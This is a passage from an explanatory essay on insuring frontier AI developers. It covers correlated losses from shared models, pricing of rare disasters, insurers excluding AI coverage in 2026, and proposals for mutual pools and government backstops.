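Making the maker or an insurer bear the loss works best for frequent harms, because an insurer that underprices them soon learns of its mistake from the claims. For a rare disaster, the lowest quote will tend to come from whichever insurer most underestimates the danger, and that insurer may collect premiums for a decade before anyone knows, much as AIG did (this comparison is an inference). Weil acknowledges that in the most extreme cases, insurers would have little more at stake than a paid auditor.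 He would require them to publish their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of risks that premiums do not reflect.

He also argues that the government would not need AI expertise, because it would only have to set coverage amounts and check that insurers were solvent. This is plausible for ordinary claims, but checking whether an insurer holds enough capital for a rare AI disaster requires estimating how likely and how large the disaster is. Insurance supervisors already struggle with private ratings of the bonds that insurers hold, a more familiar risk.

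### Does insurance make companies careful?

Insurance can also make a company careless, because someone else will pay. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff expect liability insurers to do little to make AI companies safer. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, answers that insurance helps when a company's incentives were already poor, as he believes they are in a race between AI developers. He works for a start-up that sells AI insurance, although he did the research before joining it.

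Trout's best evidence comes from nuclear power. In the 1970s, insurers with very little data estimated about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which proved to be the right order of magnitude. A government report of the time estimated one per 20,000 years. Trout also describes a case that favors the skeptics. After some cyberattacks, insurers supplied lawyers who stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, because a written record could help someone prove negligence and leave the insurer with claims to pay.

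Insurers can limit carelessness by leaving part of each loss with the customer, much as risk retention does. A deductible, under which the developer pays the first $50 million of any claim, works like a first-loss tranche. Having the developer pay 5% of every claim works like a vertical slice. As with the $100 pool, the deductible gives the developer a stronger reason to prevent small accidents, while the percentage share still matters in a large one.

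### What insurers will cover in 2026

So far most insurers are moving away from covering AI. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed in 2026 for permission to exclude it from their policies, according to CSIS's think-tank report *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). State regulators had approved over 80% of these requests by April. Existing business policies are generally thought to cover harm from AI, and the exclusions would remove that coverage as companies renew.

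Some specialist insurers sell AI coverage with conditions. Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself, and underwriters at Beazley ask customers how they govern AI before covering them. But these policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI can reportedly get no more than about $300 million of coverage. Anthropic agreed to pay five times that amount from its own funds to settle with authors over pirated books.

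AI suppliers use contracts to cap what they owe business customers, who may pass the remaining risk to consumers. This resembles a lender selling all of its loans, although CSIS does not draw the comparison. A counterpart to risk retention would be a minimum liability that developers could not contract away.

### Losses that arrive together

Insurers usually rely on their customers' losses being independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $10 million loss from AI, and charges each $120,000. It collects $120 million a year and expects to pay $100 million. If the losses are independent, claims will exceed $200 million in fewer than one year in 500. But many businesses now build on a handful of models. If all 1,000 companies use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer faces a 1% chance each year of owing $10 billion, or 83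 years of premiums. The expected cost is the same in both cases, but pooling no longer reduces the risk, as with the two bonds that always default together.

Insurers also have few past claims to base prices on. If developers have operated for a combined 20 years without a disaster, that record is likely whether the true chance of one is 1 in 50 a year (a 67% chance of no disaster in 20 years) or 1 in 1,000 (98%). For $1 billion of coverage, the fair annual premium would be $20 million in the first case and $1 million in the second. Cyber insurers had the same difficulty because most victims kept attacks quiet. LawAI explains that early policies mainly covered data breaches because state laws required companies to report them. A duty to report AI incidents could therefore lead insurers to cover more, though it would not help with disasters that have never happened.

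Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a record of losses, and charged more where they were unsure. He also expects that measures against common losses, such as protecting models from theft and containing them during tests, will reduce the chance of a catastrophe. That seems right for accidents that start with a stolen or escaped model, but less so for a danger unlike anything insurers have paid for.

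### Harm larger than any company

A developer cannot pay more than it has. If an accident with a 1% chance of happening would cause $1 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $10 billion. But a developer with $100 billion to lose faces an expected loss of only $1 billion, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Adding $50 billion of insurance, far more than anyone now sells, would raise the combined expected loss of the developer and insurer to only $1.5 billion. Insurance can cover the full harm only for smaller disasters. If a company with $2 billion could cause $10 billion of harm, $8 billion of coverage would make up the difference.

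To raise more money, Weil suggests making every frontier developer pay a share of a catastrophe that any one of them causes. US law does this for nuclear power, where an accident at one reactor means the owners of all the others are charged. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a similar plan for AI and predicts that it would give rivals a reason to monitor one another. Trout, Rune Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, propose a mutual, an insurer owned by the developers it covers, which would set standards and have members review each other's incidents. Members know the technology and would share the cost of a rival's carelessness. But they would also share an interest in standards that none of them found too expensive.

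Even the nuclear arrangement raises only about $16 billion, whereas Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Reactor owners can also pay over time from electricity sales, but a catastrophe caused by one AI developer could destroy the value of every developer in the same week, just when the others had to pay. For losses beyond what developers could pay, Weil turns to the government, which already shares the cost of large terrorist attacks with insurers, up to a total of $100 billion a year. He would also let courts impose punitive damages after a near miss, while the developer can still pay them.
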